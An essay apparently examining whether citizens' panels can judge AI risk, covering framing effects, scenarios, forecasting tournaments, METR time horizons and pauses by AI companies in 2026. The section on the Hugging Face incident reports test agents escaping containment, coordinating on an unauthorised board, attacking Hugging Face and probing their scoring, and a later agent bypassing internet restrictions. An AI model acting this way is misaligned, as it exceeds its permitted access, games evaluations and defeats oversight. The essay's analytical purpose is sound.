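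Respondents to the same survey were also easily convinced. When they considered whether the government should test AI programs before release, 83% found the opening argument in favour convincing and 60% found the opening argument against convincing, so at least 43% found both convincing. They may have been open-minded, since both arguments had merit, or they may have agreed with whatever they had just read. People who do the latter would struggle to judge claims they can't check against experience.

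### Stories and scenarios

Organisers often use scenarios when a harm is too distant to discuss directly. A scenario is a short account of one way the future might go, detailed enough for people to ask who gets hurt and who could have prevented it. Planners usually write several, based on different assumptions, so that nobody mistakes one for a forecast.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a citizens' jury in Brussels on a hypothetical AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. In the last of three eight-hour sessions, each juror wrote a utopian or dystopian story of up to 15 lines about a future with the system, saying when and where the story took place, who was there and what happened. The organisers illustrated the stories with an AI image generator. In another exercise, jurors considered which of two imaginary households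 should keep its power.

The exercises got people to discuss solidarity and vulnerability and to consider households unlike their own. They also raised the sensible doubt that some of these choices might be too complex to leave to an AI system. Fiction is useful here because jurors can learn from a story who a harm would affect, even if they can't learn how likely it is.

The method had several biases, most of which Pop Stefanija and Heyman point out themselves. They had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the project already assumed it would. One juror complained that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". This is Nordmann's pattern, with the "if" removed from the agenda. Jurors also kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could answer, since it did not exist. Their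 seven general principles, such as fairness and transparency, closely resembled the lists that experts write without consulting anyone. The choice between utopia and dystopia also left little room for the most likely outcome, a system that works fairly well but fails some people.

Only 14 of the 20 chosen jurors came to the first session, and nine remained at the last. The 20 came from about 100 people who had answered a recruitment campaign, some because they were already interested in AI. The stories therefore came from a small and probably unusual group.

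Detail creates another bias, because it makes a story more believable but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although the longer story can't be more likely than one part of it. Similarly, an AI takeover story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of happening as told. Listeners who find each step plausible will probably think the whole story is much more likely than that. Loss of control might still happen in some other way, so the calculation is a reason to doubt that particular story, but not to dismiss the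 danger.

Organisers can limit the damage by giving a panel several scenarios, including one in which the feared harm never occurs and the precautions cause harm. Members could then mark the step in each scenario that they find least likely and ask the experts about it. This exercise could have helped the brain-chip forum of 2008, whose members reacted strongly to an invented side effect.

### Deliberations on geoengineering

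In 2010 the Natural Environment Research Council, which funds British science with public money, held workshops where lay people discussed geoengineering, a technology that barely existed and might affect the whole planet. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Participants generally preferred removing carbon dioxide. They liked methods that seemed natural, such as planting trees, and did not want any method to replace cuts in emissions.

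The following year, researchers at Cardiff University held small workshops on a planned experiment. Engineers would use a balloon to lift a hose one kilometre into the air and spray water from it, to learn whether a much longer hose could one day deliver particles. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with ever using the particles. They distinguished carefully between research and use, and a panel on frontier AI would need to distinguish in a similar way between studying a dangerous ability in a secure laboratory and releasing a model that has it. The distinction is weaker than it looks in both cases, because research makes later use easier. The project's scientists cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments.

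People's conclusions about geoengineering depended a good deal on how organisers presented it. When the social scientists Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski ran focus groups that treated reflecting sunlight as a political matter as well as a technical one, participants were mostly sceptical. They would accept it only on conditions they thought unlikely, such as scientists foreseeing the side effects and governments agreeing on how to run it. In a separate experiment, people were more favourable to geoengineering after reading descriptions that compared it to natural processes.

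None of this makes the participants incompetent. A person who learns that rival governments would have to share control of the sky has a good reason to like the idea less. But an organiser of an AI panel could probably influence how favourably it views a pause by opening with either the race against China or the companies' profits. Running two panels with different opening briefings would show which conclusions hold under both.

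Geoengineering panels also had evidence that AI panels have lacked. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Researchers could therefore tell participants roughly what reflective particles do, even though nobody had deliberately sprayed any.

### After the Hugging Face incident

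In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment meant to isolate them. Over three days, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

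The messaging firm Engagious happened to be testing warnings about AI on American focus groups at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In late July the firm's script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced that argument with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

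This is suggestive but weak evidence. The firm gives no figures and had no control group, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an acknowledgement that the dangers sound like science fiction. Participants in the second round responded with film references, including *2001* and *Terminator*, so some of them may have been fitting a real event into a familiar plot. The firm was also trying to find an effective message rather than to give a balanced account.

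The incident seems to have changed what people believed more than what they wanted. In the first round, Engagious found that participants supported six measures, including government testing and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An assembly might similarly recommend outside testing for ordinary reasons. The plausibility of catastrophe matters more for costly measures, such as a long pause, that make little sense unless the danger is real.

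Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that vivid examples can be useful, because people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of a case in which things went wrong. A real incident could correct the mistake of someone who had treated loss of control as a film plot with no chance of happening. But vivid examples can also make people stop thinking about probabilities, so a panel could easily go from dismissing the risk to ignoring how likely it is.

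How much the incident should change a reasonable person's estimate depends on which parts of the feared scenario it confirms. Suppose a member thinks a permanent loss of control would require agents to break out of a secure environment, their makers to fail to stop them quickly, and nobody ever to regain control. She gave these steps chances of 20%, 10% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, for a total of 0.2%. The breakout has now happened. If she raises the first figure to 100% and leaves the others alone, her total rises to 1%, which is five times as high and a good reason to want better containment, but still far from certain. She might also raise the second figure, since OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. The third hardly changes, because people did regain control.

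An actual incident also gives a panel more than a story to examine. Members can question the engineers who investigated it, compare OpenAI's account with METR's, and ask why the isolation failed and who should have reported what to whom. Because these questions are about the past, witnesses can be shown to be wrong. Answering them takes much the same skills that juries use, and a panel would be better equipped for that than for judging what might happen in ten years.

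One well-documented event may take over the agenda. Members who have spent a morning studying the Hugging Face incident may write careful rules about escaped agents and hardly mention AI help with biological weapons, because the organisers had no comparable incident to show them. Others may be falsely reassured because the agents escaped and nothing terrible followed. Organisers could present the incident alongside tests in which containment held and a danger that has not yet produced an incident, and ask members what a more capable group of agents could have done in that week.

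## Whether AI experts judge AI risk better than informed lay people

People who object to lay panels usually assume that specialists judge a danger more accurately and don't overreact to the latest incident. Psychologists first compared expert and lay judgments on more ordinary dangers than AI. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd. Fifteen experts on risk ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

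### Deaths and dread

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, traced the gap mostly to what each group meant by "risk". The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. Lay people could estimate deaths moderately well when asked, but their judgments of risk also depended on whether a danger could kill many people at once, whether they dreaded it and whether it threatened future generations. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985) describes surveys on about 90 activities, in which people saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. They had few such worries about cars, which kill far more people.

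Someone who thinks 100 deaths in one explosion are worse than 100 separate deaths on the road disagrees with these experts about values, and there is no reason a briefing should change that. Ignorance probably explains some other disagreements between experts and the public. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, recalls that experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1987 ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, near the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and chemical waste highest. A person who has barely heard of radon can't rank it sensibly, but an hour's briefing could fix that.

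Slovic also thought a small accident could matter for what it reveals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it suggested that people did not understand the technology well enough to prevent something worse. The Hugging Face incident would barely count if risk were measured by annual deaths, but it is clearly relevant to the danger of losing control of AI. Many AI specialists would agree, because those who fear loss of control worry about the same features of a risk that Slovic's lay people did. The old contrast between experts who focus on deaths and a public that feels dread therefore fits AI poorly.

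Even for ordinary dangers, Rowe and Wright (2001) found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Their review, *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, covered the nine studies that had compared the two groups. The early studies had weak methods, and in later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways that affect how people see risk. For example, men tend to rate most dangers lower than women do, so a mostly male group of experts might rate risks lower for reasons unrelated to expertise.

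Whether AI experts judge AI risk better than informed lay people is largely untested. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) reported that only one earlier study had checked both groups' judgments of the size of risks against real death rates. In that study, 15 experts were more accurate than the lay people. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well. They questioned the assumption that experts are better at judging the size of a risk. These studies could check judgments against death rates, but no such data exist for loss of control over AI.

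### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this problem by bringing specialists together with superforecasters. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and most are not specialists in the subject. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

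The median forecasts below come from a write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. Catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving. About 30 AI specialists answered these questions.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
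| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Suppose a one-year delay in AI development would remove a tenth of that risk. By the earlier formula, the delay is justified under the specialists' estimate if extinction would be at least 330 times as bad as losing a year of AI's benefits, and under the superforecasters' estimate only if it would be at least about 2,600 times as bad. An assembly that put the ratio between 330 and 2,600 would have to decide which estimate to use.

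Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the specialists' median was still six times as high.

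Much of the rest of the dispute was about matters outside AI specialists' training. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, partly because millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of critical systems because it is efficient or refuse because it is risky. A hospital manager or a power station operator might answer that question better than a computer scientist.

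The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%, between the medians of the other two groups. But their estimates depended heavily on how the institute asked. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a comment on the institute's 2023 announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees guessed that the effect would be weaker among specialists and superforecasters.

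### Why discussion did not close the gap

Four months of discussion barely moved either group. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's peer-reviewed report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

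Participants offered more mundane reasons. On the forum where the institute announced the results, several recalled slow comment threads in which feedback could take more than a week. One never connected with any of their dozen or so teammates, most of whom were anonymous. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time.

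The institute tested some of these explanations in the spring of 2023 with 22 people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

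Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The groups also had broadly similar short-term expectations. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the risk estimates of a typical pair of opponents.

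The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned that cleverer species have often wiped out others on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. But their forecasts were much closer for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, defined broadly to include large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics' median probability was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%.

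Eighty hours of work didn't get capable forecasters to agree, so a panel probably won't settle the question over a few weekends. But lay people can understand both views, and a degree in machine learning doesn't equip anyone to judge whether the extinction of the mammoth is a good guide to the future of humanity. A panel could also use what the groups agreed on. In the tournament, both groups put AI first when asked where to send an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to reduce such risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

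### Scoring the short-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The comparison covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

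On AI, the specialists did better than the superforecasters, though both groups underestimated progress. The specialists had given the actual results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. This is some reason to trust AI specialists more about how fast AI will improve. However, all four results reflect the same rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

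Specialists can also be too optimistic about their own field. Both groups overestimated green technology, the climate specialists by more. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists in general expect more from their own technology, and AI happened to be one that advanced quickly.

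Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This result is the strongest evidence against using a lay panel to produce forecasts, although the public had no briefing comparable to an assembly's. The superforecasters' success shows that people can forecast well without specialising in AI, but it is weak evidence that a lay panel could do so. The institute chose the superforecasters for their accuracy, and a lottery would mostly pick people with no such record.

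The experts' advantage is also smaller than it sounds, since individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. A panel that needs a short-term forecast would therefore do better to use the median of many forecasts, alongside a trend line, than to ask a single invited expert.

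None of this shows who is right about extinction. People with more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the risks by 2100 than the others. The tournament also rewarded long-range forecasts by paying people for predicting what other participants would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction. But superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so the result may show only that they knew each other's views.

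### The 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey run from 20 April to 11 May. One question concerned METR's measure of the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

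This result doesn't show that the public generally forecasts AI almost as well as experts, because the question was unusually easy for an outsider. The question included a recent figure, and someone who knew nothing else could have guessed that it would double by the end of the year. The survey was also still open on 8 May, so a few respondents may have known about Mythos. The record can only rise, and it had already passed the public's median forecast with more than seven months left. It was close to passing the other two medians, and if the length of tasks keeps doubling every few months, all three will be far too low.

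The groups differed more on when a model would handle eight-hour tasks, a question that depended on their view of the technology. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The public's two medians are hard to reconcile, because they imply that task length would double to three hours within about eight months and then take another decade to reach eight hours. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. Panel members could notice such a problem in their own answers if a facilitator put the two side by side.

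Superforecasters' views on AI's long-term importance have changed more than those of experts or the public since the institute first asked about it in the summer of 2025. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology comparable to electricity, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters were the most sceptical about AI benchmarks in 2022, so they seem to be correcting themselves.

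Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. But about two-thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. Like the opinion polls on AI, the survey did not brief respondents first.

### How far apart the experts are

Anyone who wants experts to decide has to say what a government should do when the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first rounds of the institute's surveys. About half of the variation in the expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies had been predicting.

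The disagreement continued in 2026. Experts thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. How soon a government should act depends heavily on which date is right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

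Disagreement among experts can be a reason to combine their forecasts rather than ignore them, since the median forecast was more accurate than most individuals in the 2022 tournament. The median works well for questions like hydrogen prices, but less well when experts fall into two camps, because it may match nobody's view. A single median for the 22 people in the 2023 project would have hidden that half of them were around 0.12% and the other half around 20%. A panel needs to see both camps' estimates and their reasons.

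Even a careful summary can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its 2025 report on the expert panel, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader pointed out that it had misreported a question. The question asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say, not what they thought themselves. A lay panel would probably not catch that error, but the institute's specialists had missed it too.

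### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Experts' opinions also vary with where they work. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government, as well as large differences between toxicologists and lay people. The toxicologists were sharply divided about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. AI experts may also differ by employer, since many of them work for AI developers.

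People who specialise in AI's dangers are an unusual group too. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 project, staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and members of the same movement referred the worried experts to the institute. People who think extinction by AI is absurd rarely spend a career studying it, so agreement among those who do is weaker evidence than it seems.

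Dropout also narrowed the pool of experts. About 51% of them left the 2022 tournament before it ended, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the results suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and suggested giving all participants a personality test. There is some support for this in the tournament's figures. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which knowledge of AI alone wouldn't explain. But personality may not be the reason, since someone who thinks governments handle crises badly has reason to worry about all three.

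Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the field's most influential approach mixes the study of human extinction with a moral outlook that puts great value on a vast, technologically advanced future. Most people don't hold that view, yet it affects which dangers researchers study and how they define them. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to separate the study of extinction from this outlook, borrow better methods from other kinds of risk assessment, recruit a wider range of people and give the public more influence over its policy recommendations.

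The worry in the 2023 project was "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A disaster that killed four billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a century. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would find that definition bizarre. The choice of definition matters because the worried and sceptical groups nearly agreed under the wider definition of harm.

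Defenders of the field can reply that nobody needs an unusual moral outlook to object to the death of everyone alive, and that the tournament's question about losing 10% of humanity did not concern the distant future. Concern about AI has also spread well beyond the people Cremer and Kemp described, as the range of contributors to the International AI Safety Report shows. These are good replies to anyone who thinks the critique proves the danger imaginary, but they don't explain why so small a group should choose the questions. Self-selection can also work the other way, because researchers who expect AI to be safe and useful are more likely to build it.

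### What a fair test would look like

Neither the tournament nor the 2026 survey compared a briefed lay panel with experts on the same questions. The public in both was unbriefed, and the superforecasters, though well informed, were chosen for their unusual skill at forecasting. A proper comparison would select people by lottery and randomly assign them to attend a full assembly, read only its briefing, or receive neither. AI specialists and superforecasters would answer the same questions in the same week.

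Most of the questions would need answers within a year or so, such as whether an outside evaluator will report another escape or whether a company will delay a release for safety reasons. Researchers could score the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The specialists' 8.6% for the Olympiad gold medal would score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One result proves little, so the test would need dozens of questions that don't all depend on the same trend.

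Members would also need to write down their forecasts before and after hearing the experts, since a panel that copied the experts' median would score well without having judged anything. Organisers could then check whether adding the panel's forecasts to the experts' made the combined median more accurate. If it did, citizens would be improving the forecasts, even if their own were less accurate than the experts'. Otherwise, a government that wanted forecasts could save money by asking only the experts.

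Researchers can't wait until 2100 to check forecasts of extinction by that date, but they can check whether people's answers are consistent. They could ask half of each group for a percentage and half for a "1 in X", and see whether briefing brought the two sets of answers closer together. They could also ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is by 2050, and later how likely it is by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first. Specialists should take the same tests, because nobody has checked whether their 3% estimate would change if the question were asked in a different way.

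## Whether deliberation can keep pace with AI development

A panel could learn the material, question its experts well and still end up with good advice about AI systems that companies have already replaced. This objection is more serious the faster AI changes. The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### Time horizons

METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them to measure how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model usually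 finishes much sooner, so the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can work by itself.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also gives a doubling time of four months. Meta held its forum on AI agents in October 2024, and the results came out six months later, in April 2025. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would have become about 2.8 times longer in between. Over nine months, roughly the length of the French climate convention, they would become about 4.8 times longer. If the best model could do a day's work at the start of such an assembly, its successors could do about a week's work by the end.

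Other starting dates in METR's January analysis give faster and slower rates.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Four months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4.2 times | 8.5 times |

Estimates of any single model's horizon are also very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The top of that range is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap equal to nine months of growth at the 131-day rate. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and since May 2026 it has warned that readings above 16 hours with that task set are unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model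 capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A horizon 4.8 times longer doesn't mean a model 4.8 times as capable, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to months-long work is even riskier. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration, and that reasonable people could extrapolate quite different trends.

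Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend is badly misleading about ordinary work. He concludes from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies. If he is right, assemblies have more time than the table suggests.

Some evidence points the other way. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,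 and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a panel would have less to work with than METR had. Even at the slowest rate in the table, horizons would grow to 2.6 times their starting length during a nine-month assembly, so the objection doesn't depend on which rate is right.

### Six weeks in 2026

Capabilities are only part of what changes. Suppose an assembly on the pace of AI had met four times, on alternate weekends from 15 August 2026.

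Two days after the opening weekend, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, the day before members met again. On the Monday after that meeting, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI then began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber danger. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the first morning of the next meeting.

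By the eve of the final weekend, when members would have written their recommendations, OpenAI had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

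A briefing written in early August might have told members that no leading company would stop training voluntarily, and that claim would have been out of date within days of their first meeting. But the question of who should judge when a company may resume training remained at least as important throughout those six weeks. The events gave members several real cases to apply it to, so an assembly with a well-chosen question might have benefited from them.

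The pauses were too short to give an assembly much extra time, and they didn't stop everything. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models had finished training between July and October. A panel that studied only public models would have been behind the companies from the start. It couldn't count on a general slowdown either, since Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both disagreed with Amodei's call.

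### How quickly answers expire

Technical diagnoses go out of date fastest. An engineer's finding about how an agent reached the internet is useful until the company fixes the flaw, perhaps a week later. Nobody proposes an assembly to diagnose incidents, and the division of tasks already assigns them to specialists.

Rules tied to capability levels last longer, depending on how organisers word them. An assembly might, for example, recommend extra safeguards for any model with a horizon four times as long as today's best. Companies would reach that level in about eight months if horizons double every four months, or 13 months at the slowest rate in the table. The rule would start to apply then, so it would still be useful. But someone has to be able to check whether a model has reached the level. If the assembly had set it at 40 hours in the summer of 2026, METR could not have done this reliably.

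A fixed limit on computing power gradually lets more dangerous models through, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing. A rule would last longer if it required outside evaluators to try to make a model escape before its developer lets it work unsupervised, because the evaluators could update the details of the test.

Progress is also uneven. METR's November update found that models had kept improving at tasks whose results a computer can check, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A briefing's claims that AI can't find software flaws will probably go out of date before its claims that AI can't choose what to research.

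Judgments about values go out of date most slowly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American patients, doctors and advocates rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which required them to weigh waiting time, medical urgency and the years of life a transplant would add. The process took 20 years, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. The question stayed relevant throughout, though people who needed a kidney in the meantime were subject to the old rules. A panel's view of how many delayed cures to accept in exchange for a lower risk should likewise stay relevant through several generations of models, unless the estimate of lives saved changes by roughly a factor of ten.

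Legislatures have the same problem. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. At the 196-day doubling rate, horizons grew almost seventyfold in between. Lawmakers had to add rules on general-purpose models partway through because the original proposal had largely overlooked them. A nine-month assembly would have been quicker, though officials would then have needed time to turn its recommendations into law.

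### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for a fast-changing technology to settle down and its dangers to become clearer makes it harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In its early years, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads, and by the time people understood traffic and pollution, they had built their towns around cars.

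The dilemma counts against waiting for more knowledge because acting becomes more disruptive in the meantime. An order to disconnect a model, for example, will do more harm in 2030 than in 2026 if hospitals have come to rely on it by then. If control is permanently lost during the wait, there might be no later chance to decide.

But it gives early panels little reason for confidence, since one convened in 2026 may be worrying about a risk that turns out to be minor. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. An assembly could follow this advice by attaching expiry dates to its recommendations and by preferring measures that a government can drop within a year, such as outside inspection. The same advice favours a temporary pause over letting a company train a model that might escape, because a government can at least lift a pause, whatever harm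 it has done in the meantime.

### Deciding early and meeting again

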